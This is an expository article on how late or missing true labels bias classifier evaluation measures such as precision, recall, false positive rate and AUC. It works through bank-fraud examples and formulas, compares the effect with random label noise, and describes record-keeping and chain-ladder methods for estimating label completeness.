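# Evaluating classifiers when true labels arrive late or never arrive

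## How labels come to be late or missing

A classifier is a program that predicts which class a case belongs to. For example, it might use the amount and place of a card payment to predict whether the payment is fraudulent or legitimate. An evaluator measures how good the predictions are by comparing them with the true labels, the classes that the cases turn out to have. In fraud detection, medicine, advertising and software engineering, some true labels are often unavailable on the day of the test, although textbook evaluation methods assume that the evaluator has them all. Some labels arrive late, sometimes weeks or years after the prediction, and others are missing because nobody ever learns them.

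Researchers who study data streams, in which cases arrive continuously, call the wait for a true label verification latency. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) define it as the time between a case becoming available and its label becoming available, and they treat the latency as infinite if the label never arrives. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) list six standing problems in stream classification and judge latency the least addressed.

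### Scoring a classifier

Most classifiers give each case a score, usually the estimated probability that the case is positive. A case is positive if it has the outcome of interest, whether good or bad, such as a fraud, a tumour, a purchase or a bug. The user chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every case whose score reaches it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should depend on the harm of flagging a negative case and of missing a positive one. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one on a malignant tumour.

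Setting the flags against the true labels sorts the cases into four cells, which together form the confusion matrix. Suppose a bank scores 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its classifier flags 150:

| | Truly fraudulent | Truly sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (FN) | 9,810 true negatives (TN) |

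The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 60 / 150, or 40%.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags: 60 / 100, or 60%. Medical authors call it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags: 90 / 9,900, or about 0.9%.

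Recall depends only on the truly positive cases and the false positive rate only on the truly negative ones, so neither has to change when fraud becomes rarer, but precision falls. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of the 100 frauds in 10,000 payments, along with 90 legitimate payments, for a precision of 40%. If there were only 50 frauds, the same classifier would flag about 30 of them and still about 90 legitimate payments, and its precision would drop to 25%. Frauds that nobody has reported yet also make fraud look rarer than it is, which is one reason to expect late labels to affect these measures unequally.

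Unlike precision, recall and the false positive rate, AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not change with the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means no ability to tell the classes apart, and 1 means perfect separation. Van Calster and colleagues calculate the AUC of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones. That makes 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, and an AUC of 0.91 means that the malignant tumour had the higher score in about 91% of them. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the threshold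 for advanced surgery.

### The four states of a label

On any date, the evaluator has a label snapshot, which is the full set of labels as they stood on that date. Each case in the snapshot is in one of four states.

- Recorded positive: the outcome has happened and somebody has recorded it.
- Confirmed negative: something has ruled the outcome out. A borrower who pays off a mortgage early, to take an example from Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, can no longer default on it.
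- Pending: the true label is not yet known but may still arrive.
- Never checked: nobody has looked, and nobody is going to.

Most negative labels become final because a deadline passes, not because an event rules the outcome out. The deadline closes the observation window, which is the time the evaluator allows for an outcome to appear. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from delayed labels, uses the statistical term "censored" for a label that has not arrived when the window closes. Whether the deadline confirms a negative depends on what the classifier predicts. If it predicts whether a customer will buy within 30 days, a customer who has not bought by day 30 is negative by definition. If it predicts whether the customer will ever buy, the label is still unknown at day 30. A pending case still provides some information while the window is open, since a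 customer who has not bought by day 7 is less likely to buy at all.

An evaluator may have to wait for a true label or may never get one. Under rules published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a card issuer can receive a cardholder's notice of a billing error up to 60 days after the first statement that shows the charge, so a fraudulent payment made in January may not be recorded as fraud until March. Similarly, if a shopper clicks an advertisement on Monday and buys on Friday, until the purchase that click looks the same as one that never leads to a sale. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) reports that a file in the open-source program BookKeeper, BookieProtocol.java, appeared bug-free in releases 7 and 8, and that the mistake could be seen only in hindsight, after release 11. A label may never arrive if a doctor judges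 a patient to be at low risk and doesn't order the biopsy that would have settled the diagnosis.

When software bugs are discovered late, the resulting label errors run in one direction only. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) calls a bug "dormant" if developers discover it several releases after introducing it. In the projects studied, most bugs were dormant for more than a fifth of all releases. A dormant bug can make a faulty file look clean but not the reverse, because a file is labelled positive only once developers have fixed a bug in it, and no later discovery changes that label. Random label noise, such as an annotator's slips, can turn negatives into positives as easily as the reverse. Late labels cause errors in only one direction if positives are confirmed before they are recorded. A bank that records a fraud at the first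 complaint, and removes it if the complaint fails, has errors in both directions.

Evaluators usually either count pending and never-checked cases as negative or leave them out.

A case recorded as negative only because no positive outcome has been reported so far is an assumed negative. Yin and colleagues call such labels provisional. When a snapshot counts these cases as negative, its share of positives estimates the true rate multiplied by the completeness, c, which is the share of truly positive cases recorded as positive by the snapshot date. If 3% of a year's mortgages are going to default and 40% of those defaults have happened, the snapshot shows 1.2%. The confusion matrix is also affected, because an unreported fraud that the classifier correctly flagged is counted as a false positive, and one that it missed is counted as a true negative.

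Leaving out the unlabelled cases means calculating every measure on the known labels alone, which Gomes and colleagues describe as the way to test a classifier on a partly labelled stream. The results can be badly wrong, depending on why the other labels are unknown, even though leaving those cases out seems more careful because it doesn't assign them labels.

### Three reasons for a missing label

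Statisticians classify the reasons data are missing using a typology that Donald Rubin published in 1976, and *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (2023) restates it for labels. Here x is what the evaluator can observe about a case, y is its true label, and r is 1 if the label is known and 0 if it is not. A case has r = 0 while its label is pending.

- Labels are missing completely at random if r is independent of both x and y. A bank that picks 2% of its payments by lottery and investigates every one of them has labels of this kind.
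- Labels are missing at random if r may depend on x but, among cases with the same x, has nothing to do with y. A lender that grants loans strictly by score, and learns about repayment only from the people who got one, is an example.
- Labels are missing not at random in every other situation, that is, when r depends on y even among cases that look alike. Card fraud is a likely example: customers report some frauds within days while others take months, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that the early labels may not represent the rest, because the frauds that people confirm first are the ones that are easier to detect.

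The term "missing at random" is confusing because it does not mean that the known labels are a random sample. Unless labels are missing *completely* at random, leaving out the unlabelled cases generally gives a biased estimate (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025, *Model Evaluation in the Dark*).

If the bank chooses payments to investigate by lottery, they are a small but representative sample of all 10,000, so precision and recall are correct apart from sampling error. If it investigates only the 150 flagged payments, the evaluator knows of 60 frauds and 90 sound payments. Precision is 40%, which is correct, but recall comes out as 60 / 60, or 100%, because the calculation leaves out the 40 frauds that the classifier missed. This is selective checking, in which someone's decision or the classifier's own output determines which cases get a true label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream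 Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) classifies it as missing at random, because which cases are checked depends on the classifier's output, and the evaluator can see that output.

When an ad click leads to a purchase, its label is known the day the purchase happens, but a click that leads to no purchase is confirmed as a negative only when the observation window closes. If an evaluator takes last week's clicks under a 30-day window and leaves out the pending ones, only the clicks that led to purchases remain. Any classifier that predicts a purchase for at least one of them then has a precision of 100%, and the false positive rate is undefined because there are no known negatives to divide by.

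Delay alone need not bias a performance estimate. If every label took exactly 30 days to arrive whatever the outcome, leaving out the pending cases would give a sound estimate of last month's performance. According to Prati and de Faria, selection bias arises when either the delay or which labels arrive depends on the classifier or on the label; otherwise the estimate is merely out of date.

Dervovic and Cashmore note that it is difficult to determine why labels are missing without access to the process that produced the data. Checking whether missingness depends on the label would require the missing labels. The evaluator therefore has to reason from how the labels come about, asking who reports an outcome, who decides to check, and what closes a case. Counting unknown cases as negative makes this even harder, because the data no longer show which labels are missing.

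### Worse classifiers and wrong measurements

A developer fits the classifier to labeled past cases (the training data), and an evaluator then scores it on other labeled cases (the test data). Late or missing labels in the training data make the classifier worse. In the test data, they make the measurement of its performance wrong without changing the classifier.

Yin and colleagues give an example of late labels harming training. They trained classifiers on mortgage records as these stood on past dates, counting every default that had not yet happened as a negative, and compared the predictions with what borrowers later did. For the six most recent years of loans, the median error in the predicted default rate was 59 to 66%, and the typical prediction was always too low. Because the comparison used later outcomes, the errors came from what the classifiers had learned rather than from the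 test.

Ahluwalia and colleagues separate the two harms in a study of 15 types of classifier that predict which files contain bugs in 19 open-source projects. For each project, they discarded the latest releases until they expected only about 1% of the labels in the last remaining release to be wrong. They used the first two thirds of the remaining data for training and the last third for testing. They then made two versions of the training data with the same files and features, one labelled with everything known by the end of the project and the other with only what was known when the training period closed. They trained each classifier on each version and tested it on the same clean data, so any gap between the two results was due to harm done in training. Recall fell significantly for all 15 classifiers, with a large effect, while precision did not change significantly. This is roughly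 what one would expect, since a classifier trained on buggy files labelled as bug-free flags fewer files like them.

"Clean" may overstate the quality of the test data. The same researchers had earlier estimated that in most of these projects, more than 25% of the faulty files remain unidentified even after half the releases are gone. This figure and the 1% can both hold if the 1% is a share of all files and faulty files are few, but in that case many bugs were still missing from the test data.

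Ahluwalia and colleagues also studied the harm from late labels in evaluation data. The resulting ranking of classifiers was only slightly correlated with the true ranking and rarely identified the best ones. A team relying on it would probably have chosen the wrong classifier, even though none of the candidates had become worse.

When training and test labels share the same fault, the harm to the classifier and the harm to its evaluation can hide each other. A fraud classifier that has learned to recognise only quickly reported fraud will do well on a test that counts only quickly reported fraud as fraud. If it is improved to catch slowly reported fraud as well, it will flag payments that the test still treats as legitimate, and its measured precision may fall. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reviews literature on label noise more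 generally, according to which wrong labels distort the boundary a classifier learns and also make its performance look much better than its accuracy on clean data.

A method that makes training more tolerant of bad labels does not fix a test that uses bad labels, so the test cannot reliably show whether the method worked. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) notes that earlier research nonetheless focused mostly on making models robust to noisy labels and seldom examined how far those labels undermine confidence in the reported results.

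## Calculating the error in precision, recall and AUC

Counting an unreported positive as a negative moves that case from one cell of the confusion matrix to another. An evaluator who knows how many cases moved, and from which cells, can calculate the error in every measure.

Suppose a bank runs a classifier on 10,000 payments that its older rules picked out as unusual, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 9,000 are legitimate. The classifier flags 800 of the frauds and 450 of the legitimate payments. Its recall is 0.80, its false positive rate is 0.05, its precision is 0.64 (800 / 1,250) and its AUC is 0.93. The evaluator can't calculate these metrics yet because, on the date of the label snapshot, the bank has recorded only 600 of the frauds and counts every other payment as legitimate. Completeness, c, is therefore 0.6, and 400 labels are wrong.

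### When lateness has nothing to do with the score

In the simplest case, a fraud with a high score is no more likely to be on record than a fraud with a low one. The bank has then recorded 60% of the 800 frauds that the classifier flagged and 60% of the 200 that it missed, and the evaluator sees these counts:

| | Recorded as fraud | Counted as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 770 (450 legitimate, 320 unreported frauds) |
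| Not flagged | 120 | 8,630 (8,550 legitimate, 80 unreported frauds) |

Measured recall is 480 / 600, or 0.80, which is correct. The 600 recorded frauds are a fair sample of all 1,000, so the classifier flags the same share of them. In symbols, measured recall is c × TP / (c × TP + c × FN), and c cancels. The smaller sample raises the standard error from about 0.013 to about 0.016.

Precision has no such protection. The number of flagged payments doesn't depend on any label, so the denominator stays at 1,250 while the numerator drops from 800 to 480:

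measured precision = c × true precision

That gives a measured precision of 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384. Of the 770 payments that look like false alarms, 320 are unreported frauds. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured precision of only 0.6. The same factor applies at every threshold, so the whole precision-recall curve shrinks to 60% of its height.

This loss is larger than rarer fraud alone would cause. If only 600 of the 10,000 payments really were fraudulent, the same classifier would flag 480 frauds and 470 legitimate payments, for a precision of 0.505. The measured precision is lower still because the flagged payments also include 320 unreported frauds, which are counted as false positives.

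These formulas assume that every positive has the same chance c of being on record. This is the standard assumption in learning from positive and unlabelled data, a branch of machine learning for data in which some positives have labels and no negatives do. Bekker and Davis (2018), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call c the label frequency and the assumption "selected completely at random". They point out that under this assumption one can estimate recall from such data but not precision. Estimating precision also requires c, which the data alone can't determine, because a small number of recorded positives can mean either that positives are rare or that most of them are still unrecorded. For example, the bank's 600 recorded frauds could be 60% of 1,000 frauds or 75% of 800.

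The data do set a floor for c. True precision can't exceed 1, so c must be at least the measured precision, 0.384. The same reasoning applies to any group of payments. If the bank has recorded 55% of a group as fraud, and c is the same for all payments, then c is at least 0.55. Bekker and Davis describe a method that searches for the group with the highest floor.

Researchers often rely on another source for the share of unlabelled examples that are positive. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) evaluates classifiers that predict which compounds chemists will be able to make. A compound that nobody has made may be impossible to make or merely untried, so the paper estimates precision by assuming that 8.1% of the unlabelled compounds are positive, a figure from earlier work. The true share is probably higher for one of its two data sets, which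 would make the estimate too low.

AUC and the false positive rate both use the assumed negatives, so their error depends on how many true positives are hidden there. Let b be the share of true positives among the assumed negatives. For the bank it is 400 / 9,400, or about 0.043. With π for prevalence, the general expression is

b = (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, show. The false positive rate becomes a blend of two rates, because the classifier flags the true negatives at the true false positive rate and the hidden positives at a rate equal to recall:

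measured false positive rate = (1 − b) × true false positive rate + b × recall

For the bank this is 0.082 instead of 0.05.

To see what happens to AUC, pick one recorded fraud and one assumed negative at random. With probability 1 − b the assumed negative really is legitimate, and the fraud has the higher score with probability AUC. With probability b it is an unreported fraud. The two cases are then both frauds, with scores drawn from the same distribution, and either is equally likely to have the higher score. Therefore

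measured AUC = (1 − b) × AUC + b / 2

The bank's snapshot contains 600 × 9,400 = 5,640,000 such pairs. In 5,400,000 of them the second payment is legitimate, and the first scores higher 93% of the time. In the other 240,000 the second payment is a hidden fraud, and the first scores higher half the time. The first payment therefore scores higher in 5,142,000 pairs, so the measured AUC is about 0.912. The loss is b × (AUC − 0.5), or 0.018, which is much smaller than the loss in precision because there are only 400 hidden frauds among 9,000 legitimate payments.

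Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived the same relations and tested them on twelve public data sets with known labels. They kept the labels of 1,000 positives (100 in the smaller data sets), treated the remaining cases as unlabelled and counted them as negative. They repeated this fifty times with different random choices. On the Bank data set, where about 9.5% of the assumed negatives were really positive, the true AUC was 0.884 and the measured AUC was 0.842. The formula predicts a measured AUC of 0.848. Across the data sets, the error in the area under the precision–recall curve was much larger than the error in AUC, as one would expect if the mislabelled positives mainly affect precision.

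The formula for b assumes that the evaluator removes the recorded positives from the pool and counts the rest as negative, as happens in a label snapshot. Some studies instead compare the recorded positives with a separate sample of the whole population. In that design, b equals the prevalence, which is 0.10 for the bank, and AUC would be 0.887 rather than 0.912. Wang and colleagues found that published comparisons of learning algorithms usually ignore this difference, which disadvantages algorithms built for the separate-sample design.

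If c is constant, late labels don't change which classifier scores best on a given snapshot. Every classifier's measured precision shrinks by the same factor, and Wang and colleagues prove that the order by AUC also stays the same. The gaps between classifiers do shrink, so a lead of 0.05 in precision appears as 0.03. It isn't safe to compare a classifier with a fixed target or with a result from an older, more complete snapshot. For example, a bank that requires a precision of 0.5 would reject this classifier, even though its true precision is 0.64.

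The preserved ranking by AUC also doesn't show whether a classifier has a sensible threshold. In one test on a set of photographs called ImageNette, Wang and colleagues chose the settings of the VPU algorithm by its measured AUC. The resulting classifier had a true AUC of 0.785 but an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.24. Choosing the settings by estimated accuracy gave almost the same AUC and an F1 score of 0.73.

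Missing fraud labels distort measured calibration in the same way as measured precision. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns a group of payments a 50% chance of fraud, but the snapshot shows fraud in only 30% of them, the classifier looks overconfident. A classifier trained on the same snapshot would learn to predict 30% for these payments, which is too low, yet it would look well calibrated.

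### When lateness depends on the score

A constant c is convenient but often implausible. When a classifier flags a payment, somebody may investigate it, so a fraud is recorded sooner. Obvious frauds are also easier for both the classifier to flag and the customer to notice. Suppose the bank has recorded 70% of the frauds that the classifier flagged and 20% of those that it missed. The records then contain 560 flagged frauds and 40 missed ones, so the total is again 600 and the number of wrong labels is again 400. Recall is now 560 / 600, or 0.933, and precision is 560 / 1,250, or 0.448.

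The bank can also record a larger share of the missed frauds than of the flagged ones. If it blocks the payments that the classifier flags, customers never see a charge and have nothing to report, whereas the missed frauds appear on their statements. Suppose the bank has recorded 50% of the flagged frauds (400) and 100% of the missed ones (200). Recall is then 400 / 600, or 0.667, and precision is 400 / 1,250, or 0.32.

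Both results follow from splitting completeness in two. Write c₁ for completeness among the flagged positives, c₂ for completeness among the missed positives, and c for completeness overall:

measured precision = c₁ × true precision

measured recall = (c₁ / c) × true recall

where c = recall × c₁ + (1 − recall) × c₂

Measured precision is too low in both examples. Late reporting can't make it too high as long as unreported cases count as negative and every recorded positive is genuine, because c₁ is a share and can't exceed 1. Measured recall is too high when flagged positives are recorded sooner than missed ones, and too low when they are recorded later.

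The formulas also show that knowing overall completeness, c, isn't enough to correct the measured precision. In both examples c is 0.6 and the true precision is 0.64, but dividing the measured precision by c gives 0.747 in the first and 0.533 in the second.

The four cells limit the measured AUC to a range. Every flagged fraud has a higher score than the 95% of legitimate payments that the classifier didn't flag, and the share of legitimate payments that score lower than a fraud must average 0.93 over all frauds. Suppose also that lateness is unrelated to the score within the flagged frauds and within the missed ones. The measured AUC then lies between 0.932 and 0.963 if the bank has recorded 70% of the flagged frauds and 20% of the missed ones, and between 0.860 and 0.892 if it has recorded 50% of the flagged frauds and all of the missed ones. With a constant c, late labels can only lower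 the measured AUC of a classifier that does better than chance, but they can raise it when the bank records easy positives first.

Estimated recall seems more likely to be too high than too low. Bekker and Davis describe the "probabilistic gap" assumption, that positives resembling negatives are less likely to be labeled. They think it is natural in many applications, since diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose and people click more readily on the advertisements that interest them most. A reasonable classifier gives these borderline positives low scores, so estimated recall is too high under this assumption. For it to be too low, something specific, such as the bank's blocking of flagged payments, seems to be needed to keep detected positives from being recorded.

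When lateness depends on the score, the measured ranking of classifiers can be wrong. Suppose the bank tests a second classifier that has a true precision of 0.80 and is good at finding frauds that customers are slow to notice. If the bank has recorded only half of the frauds this classifier flags, its measured precision is 0.40. The first classifier has a lower true precision of 0.64, but 70% of the frauds it flags are on record, so its measured precision is higher, at 0.448. A similar effect may explain the changes in ranking that Ahluwalia and colleagues found in Apache software projects.

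### The same number of random errors

Random label noise has a very different effect, even when it makes the same number of labels wrong. Suppose the bank is no longer waiting for reports, but a clerk randomly mislabels 4% of the frauds and 4% of the legitimate payments. The clerk labels 40 frauds as legitimate and 360 legitimate payments as fraud, which is again 400 wrong labels.

The classifier flagged 800 frauds, of which 768 still have the right label, and 450 legitimate payments, of which 18 are now labelled as fraud. The measured precision is therefore 786 / 1,250, or 0.629, which is close to the true value of 0.64. The bank's records now label 960 real frauds and 360 legitimate payments as fraud, so the measured recall is 786 / 1,320, or 0.595.

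AUC needs a more general formula, because each recorded class now contains some members of the other. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, provide one. Let a be the share of true negatives among the recorded positives, and let b, as before, be the share of true positives among the recorded negatives. Then

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × AUC + (a + b) / 2

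One can check this by sorting the pairs of a recorded positive and a recorded negative into three groups:

- In a share (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs both labels are right, and the recorded positive has the higher score with probability AUC.
- In a share ab both labels are wrong, so the pair is back to front, and the probability is 1 − AUC.
- In the rest exactly one label is wrong, both cases belong to the same class, and the probability is one half.

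Adding these up gives the formula. It requires that, within each class, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the score.

Menon and colleagues also show how to get a and b from the error rates. Suppose a fraction r₁ of the true positives and a fraction r₂ of the true negatives have the wrong label. The share of cases recorded as positive is then π′ = (1 − r₁)π + r₂(1 − π), and

a = r₂(1 − π) / π′ and b = r₁π / (1 − π′)

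Late labels are the special case where r₂ is 0 and r₁ is 1 − c, which makes a equal to 0 and gives the earlier formula. For the careless clerk, both rates are 0.04, so π′ is 0.132, a is 0.273 and b is 0.005. The measured AUC is 0.811.

| | True value | Late, unrelated to score (60% of all frauds on record) | Late, flagged frauds first (70% and 20%) | Late, missed frauds first (50% and 100%) | Random noise (4% of each class) |
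|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.448 | 0.320 | 0.629 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| False positive rate | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.053 |
| AUC | 0.930 | 0.912 | 0.932 to 0.963 | 0.860 to 0.892 | 0.811 |

Each of the four columns of measured values comes from 400 wrong labels in 10,000, so a reader who knows only that 4% of the labels are wrong can conclude very little about how far to trust a result.

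Random noise barely changes measured precision but lowers recall and AUC, while late labels with a constant c lower precision and have little effect on the other two. This happens because frauds are rare. There are nine legitimate payments for every fraud, so 360 of the clerk's 400 mistakes record a legitimate payment as a fraud, and these make up 27% of the recorded frauds. Recall is calculated entirely from that small group. The classifier correctly leaves 342 of the 360 payments unflagged, and each one counts as a missed fraud. Late labels put all 400 mistakes among the recorded negatives, a much larger group, where they make up only 4%. Precision depends only on the flagged payments. Among those, the clerk's mistakes remove 32 recorded frauds and add 18 false ones, a net loss of 14, whereas late reporting removes 320.

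Much of the difference between late labels and random errors disappears when frauds and legitimate payments are equally common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent, 400 late labels (a c of 0.92) would lower AUC to 0.898, and 400 random errors would lower it to 0.896. The difference grows as fraud becomes rarer. If only 100 payments were fraudulent, the clerk's 4% error rate would leave 96 frauds correctly labelled but label 396 legitimate payments as fraud, lowering recall to about 0.20 and AUC to about 0.58. Late reporting with a c of 0.6 would leave recall at 0.80 and AUC at 0.928.

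Random noise can raise measured precision. With an error rate of r in both classes, measured precision is P + r(1 − 2P), where P is the true precision, so noise moves it towards one half. With 100 frauds, the bank's true precision is 0.139. The clerk's mistakes raise the measured value to 0.168, while late reporting lowers it to 0.083.

Late labels and false positives can occur together, as when a bank records a fraud at the first complaint. Jain and colleagues also tested this combination. In the Bank data set, the true AUC was 0.884. Hidden positives alone lowered the measured AUC to 0.842, and it fell to 0.819 when 5% of the recorded positives were really negative.

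More encouragingly, Menon and colleagues conclude from their formula that as long as a + b is less than 1, the classifier with the highest measured AUC also has the highest true AUC, so one can find it without knowing a or b. That result covers random noise and constant-c lateness, but not lateness that depends on the score. A large a + b still shrinks the measured differences between classifiers and makes them harder to tell from chance.

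### Errors that depend on age and fade with time

Unlike random noise, late labels affect measured precision more among newer payments, which an average over all 10,000 payments doesn't show. Suppose 3,000 of the payments are older than the observation window, so all 300 of their frauds are on record, and 7,000 are newer, with 300 of their 700 frauds on record. Overall completeness is still 0.6, but measured precision is 0.64 among the older payments and 0.274 among the newer ones. A chart of precision by month would drop steeply in the most recent months, although the classifier hasn't changed. The careless clerk's mistakes would give a precision of about 0.629 in both groups.

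A drop like this can set off an alarm meant for a failing classifier. Prati and de Faria study a related false alarm in a simulation with a fixed recall and a fixed false positive rate. When they cut the share of positives from 50% to 5%, the F1 score fell by 0.49, while recall and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) moved by less than 0.01. They advise monitoring recall and specificity instead of F1 or precision. This advice is only partly sound when labels arrive late. Measured recall holds steady if c is constant, but if flagged frauds are recorded first, it is highest in the newest data, which can hide a real decline.

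Lateness is often related to features as well. Bekker and Davis note that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their socioeconomic status and the severity of their symptoms. A classifier that uses such features will produce scores related to lateness, which is one cause of the score-dependent errors. Lateness can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the bank's classifier has a precision of 0.64 for both business and private customers, but businesses check their accounts daily, so the bank has recorded 80% of the frauds against them and only 40% of the frauds against private customers. The measured precision is 0.512 for businesses and 0.256 for private customers. This gap comes entirely from how quickly customers report fraud, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the classifier treats private customers unfairly.

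Waiting removes this kind of error, at least for positives that somebody eventually reports. If the evaluator rescores the classifier's original predictions for the same 10,000 payments on later snapshots, the measured precision rises from 0.384 to 0.512 when c reaches 0.8, and to 0.608 when c reaches 0.95. Random mistakes, by contrast, stay in the data until somebody rechecks the labels.

This gives a simple test of whether labels are still arriving. If the errors are one-sided, measured precision for a fixed set of predictions and a fixed threshold can only rise or stay level between snapshots. If it rises, late positives are coming in. If it falls, the bank must have withdrawn some recorded frauds, so the errors run in both directions. Recall is less useful because late positives can move it either way. For example, if the bank records flagged frauds first, measured recall starts at 0.933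 and falls towards 0.80 as reports of the missed frauds arrive.

### When the evaluator leaves pending cases out

Using only the payments whose labels are final avoids relying on assumed negatives, but it often replaces an error in one direction with an error in the other. As with ad clicks, positives become final early, while negatives become final only when the observation window closes. Prati and de Faria observe that the labels that have arrived then over-represent the class that people confirm first.

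With 3,000 payments older than the window and 7,000 newer, the final labels are those of the 600 recorded frauds and of the 2,700 older legitimate payments. If lateness is unrelated to the score, the classifier has flagged 480 of these frauds and 135 of these legitimate payments. Precision comes out at 480 / 615, or 0.780, when the truth is 0.64. Fraud appears to make up 18% of payments instead of 10%. If d is the share of true negatives whose labels are final, and P is again the true precision, then

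precision on final labels = cP / (cP + d(1 − P))

This is too high whenever c is greater than d. With d at 0, the formula gives the meaningless 100% of the ad-click example.

Measured precision can also be too low. When borrowers pay off mortgages early, the labels for those loans may become final long before most defaults occur. If 60% of the negatives and 30% of the positives were final, a true precision of 0.64 would be measured as 0.47.

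The other measures are correct on the final labels. Recall is 480 / 600, or 0.80, the false positive rate is 135 / 2,700, or 0.05, and AUC is 0.93. Each is calculated within the two classes, so over-representing one class doesn't affect it, provided that the final cases in each class are typical of that class. This condition fails when lateness depends on the score. Recall is then wrong by exactly the same amount as before, because it uses only recorded positives, and leaving out the pending cases doesn't change those.

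The two ways of treating pending cases can put limits on precision. Counting them as negative gives 0.384, which is no higher than the true precision if every recorded positive is genuine. Leaving them out gives 0.780, which is too high if flagged positives become final sooner than flagged negatives. If both conditions hold, the true precision lies between these values, but the interval here is too wide to decide much. Dervovic and Cashmore calculate limits that need no assumption about which class becomes final first. They suppose first that the classifier is right about every unlabelled case, then that it is wrong about every one. For the bank, this gives limits of 0.892 and 0.384. In their own experiments, with 10% to 30% of the labels missing, they judged such limits too loose to be useful.

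In the bank's example, the evaluator can leave cases out without distorting precision by choosing them by age instead of by whether a label has arrived. This means dropping all 7,000 newer payments, including the 300 that the bank already knows are frauds. Among the remaining 3,000, the classifier flagged 240 frauds and 135 legitimate payments, so precision is 240 / 375 = 0.64.

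## Dating the labels and measuring how many are still to come

To correct a measurement for late labels, an evaluator needs to know the completeness, c. The evaluator can estimate c from the arrival dates of past labels, which show how quickly positives are usually found, but not from a single snapshot of the labels. Many databases lose those dates by overwriting a case's old status with its new one.

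### What to record

For every case, the evaluator should store when the classifier made its prediction, when the label arrived, and when anybody later changed it. The entry for the prediction should include the score, the threshold and the version of the classifier, since a retrained classifier may score the same case differently. The history of one payment might look like this:

| Date | Entry |
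|---|---|
| 3 January | Score 0.82, flagged |
| 9 February | Recorded as fraud after a complaint |
| 20 March | Complaint fails, payment confirmed as legitimate |

The evaluator rebuilds the label snapshot for any date by taking the latest entry made on or before that date. This payment was an assumed negative on 31 January, a recorded positive on 28 February and a confirmed negative on 31 March. A database that keeps only the current status would show it as legitimate on all three dates, and nobody could tell that a classifier trained in February had learned from a wrong label.

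The label's date should be the day it reached the evaluator's data. If a customer complains on 1 February but the fraud team uploads its cases on the 28th, a classifier trained on the 15th could not have used that label.

### The completeness curve

The completeness curve gives the share of eventual positives recorded by each age. Oliveira and colleagues distinguish constant delays from random ones. A constant delay would make the curve jump from 0 to 100% at a single age, while random delays make it climb gradually.

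Suppose that 200 frauds among each month's payments eventually come to light, all within four months. On 31 July a bank looks back at the payments it processed from January to June, counting age from the end of the month of payment:

| Month of payment | Frauds on record after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| February | 80 | 140 | 180 | 200 |
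| March | 80 | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| April | 80 | 140 | 180 | not yet known |
| May | 80 | 140 | not yet known | not yet known |
| June | 80 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

Only the payments from January to March are old enough for fraud reports to have stopped. Their 600 frauds give the reporting curve: 240 (40%) were on record after one month, 420 (70%) after two, 540 (90%) after three and all 600 (100%) after four.

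It is tempting to use every recorded fraud, including the recent ones, because that gives a sample of 1,000 instead of 600. The result is wrong:

| Age | Curve from January to March | Curve from all recorded frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 48% |
| 2 months | 70% | 78% |
| 3 months | 90% | 94% |
| 4 months | 100% | 100% |

A fraud from June is in the data only if somebody reported it within a month. Including June makes reporting look faster than it is, because the slower reports are missing, so the bank would underestimate how many fraud reports are still to come. If 40% of frauds are really reported within a month, June's 80 recorded frauds imply the correct total of 200, but an inflated estimate of 48% would give only 167.

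The evaluator can still use recent cases by comparing the count at each age only with the count at the next. Among the payments from January to May, 400 frauds were on record after one month and 700 after two, a ratio of 4/7. For payments from January to April, the ratio between two and three months is 560/720, or 7/9. The ratio between three and four months is 540/600, or 9/10. Multiplying the three ratios gives 40% again, but this estimate uses data from as late as May. Insurers call this method the chain ladder and use it to estimate claims that customers have not yet reported.

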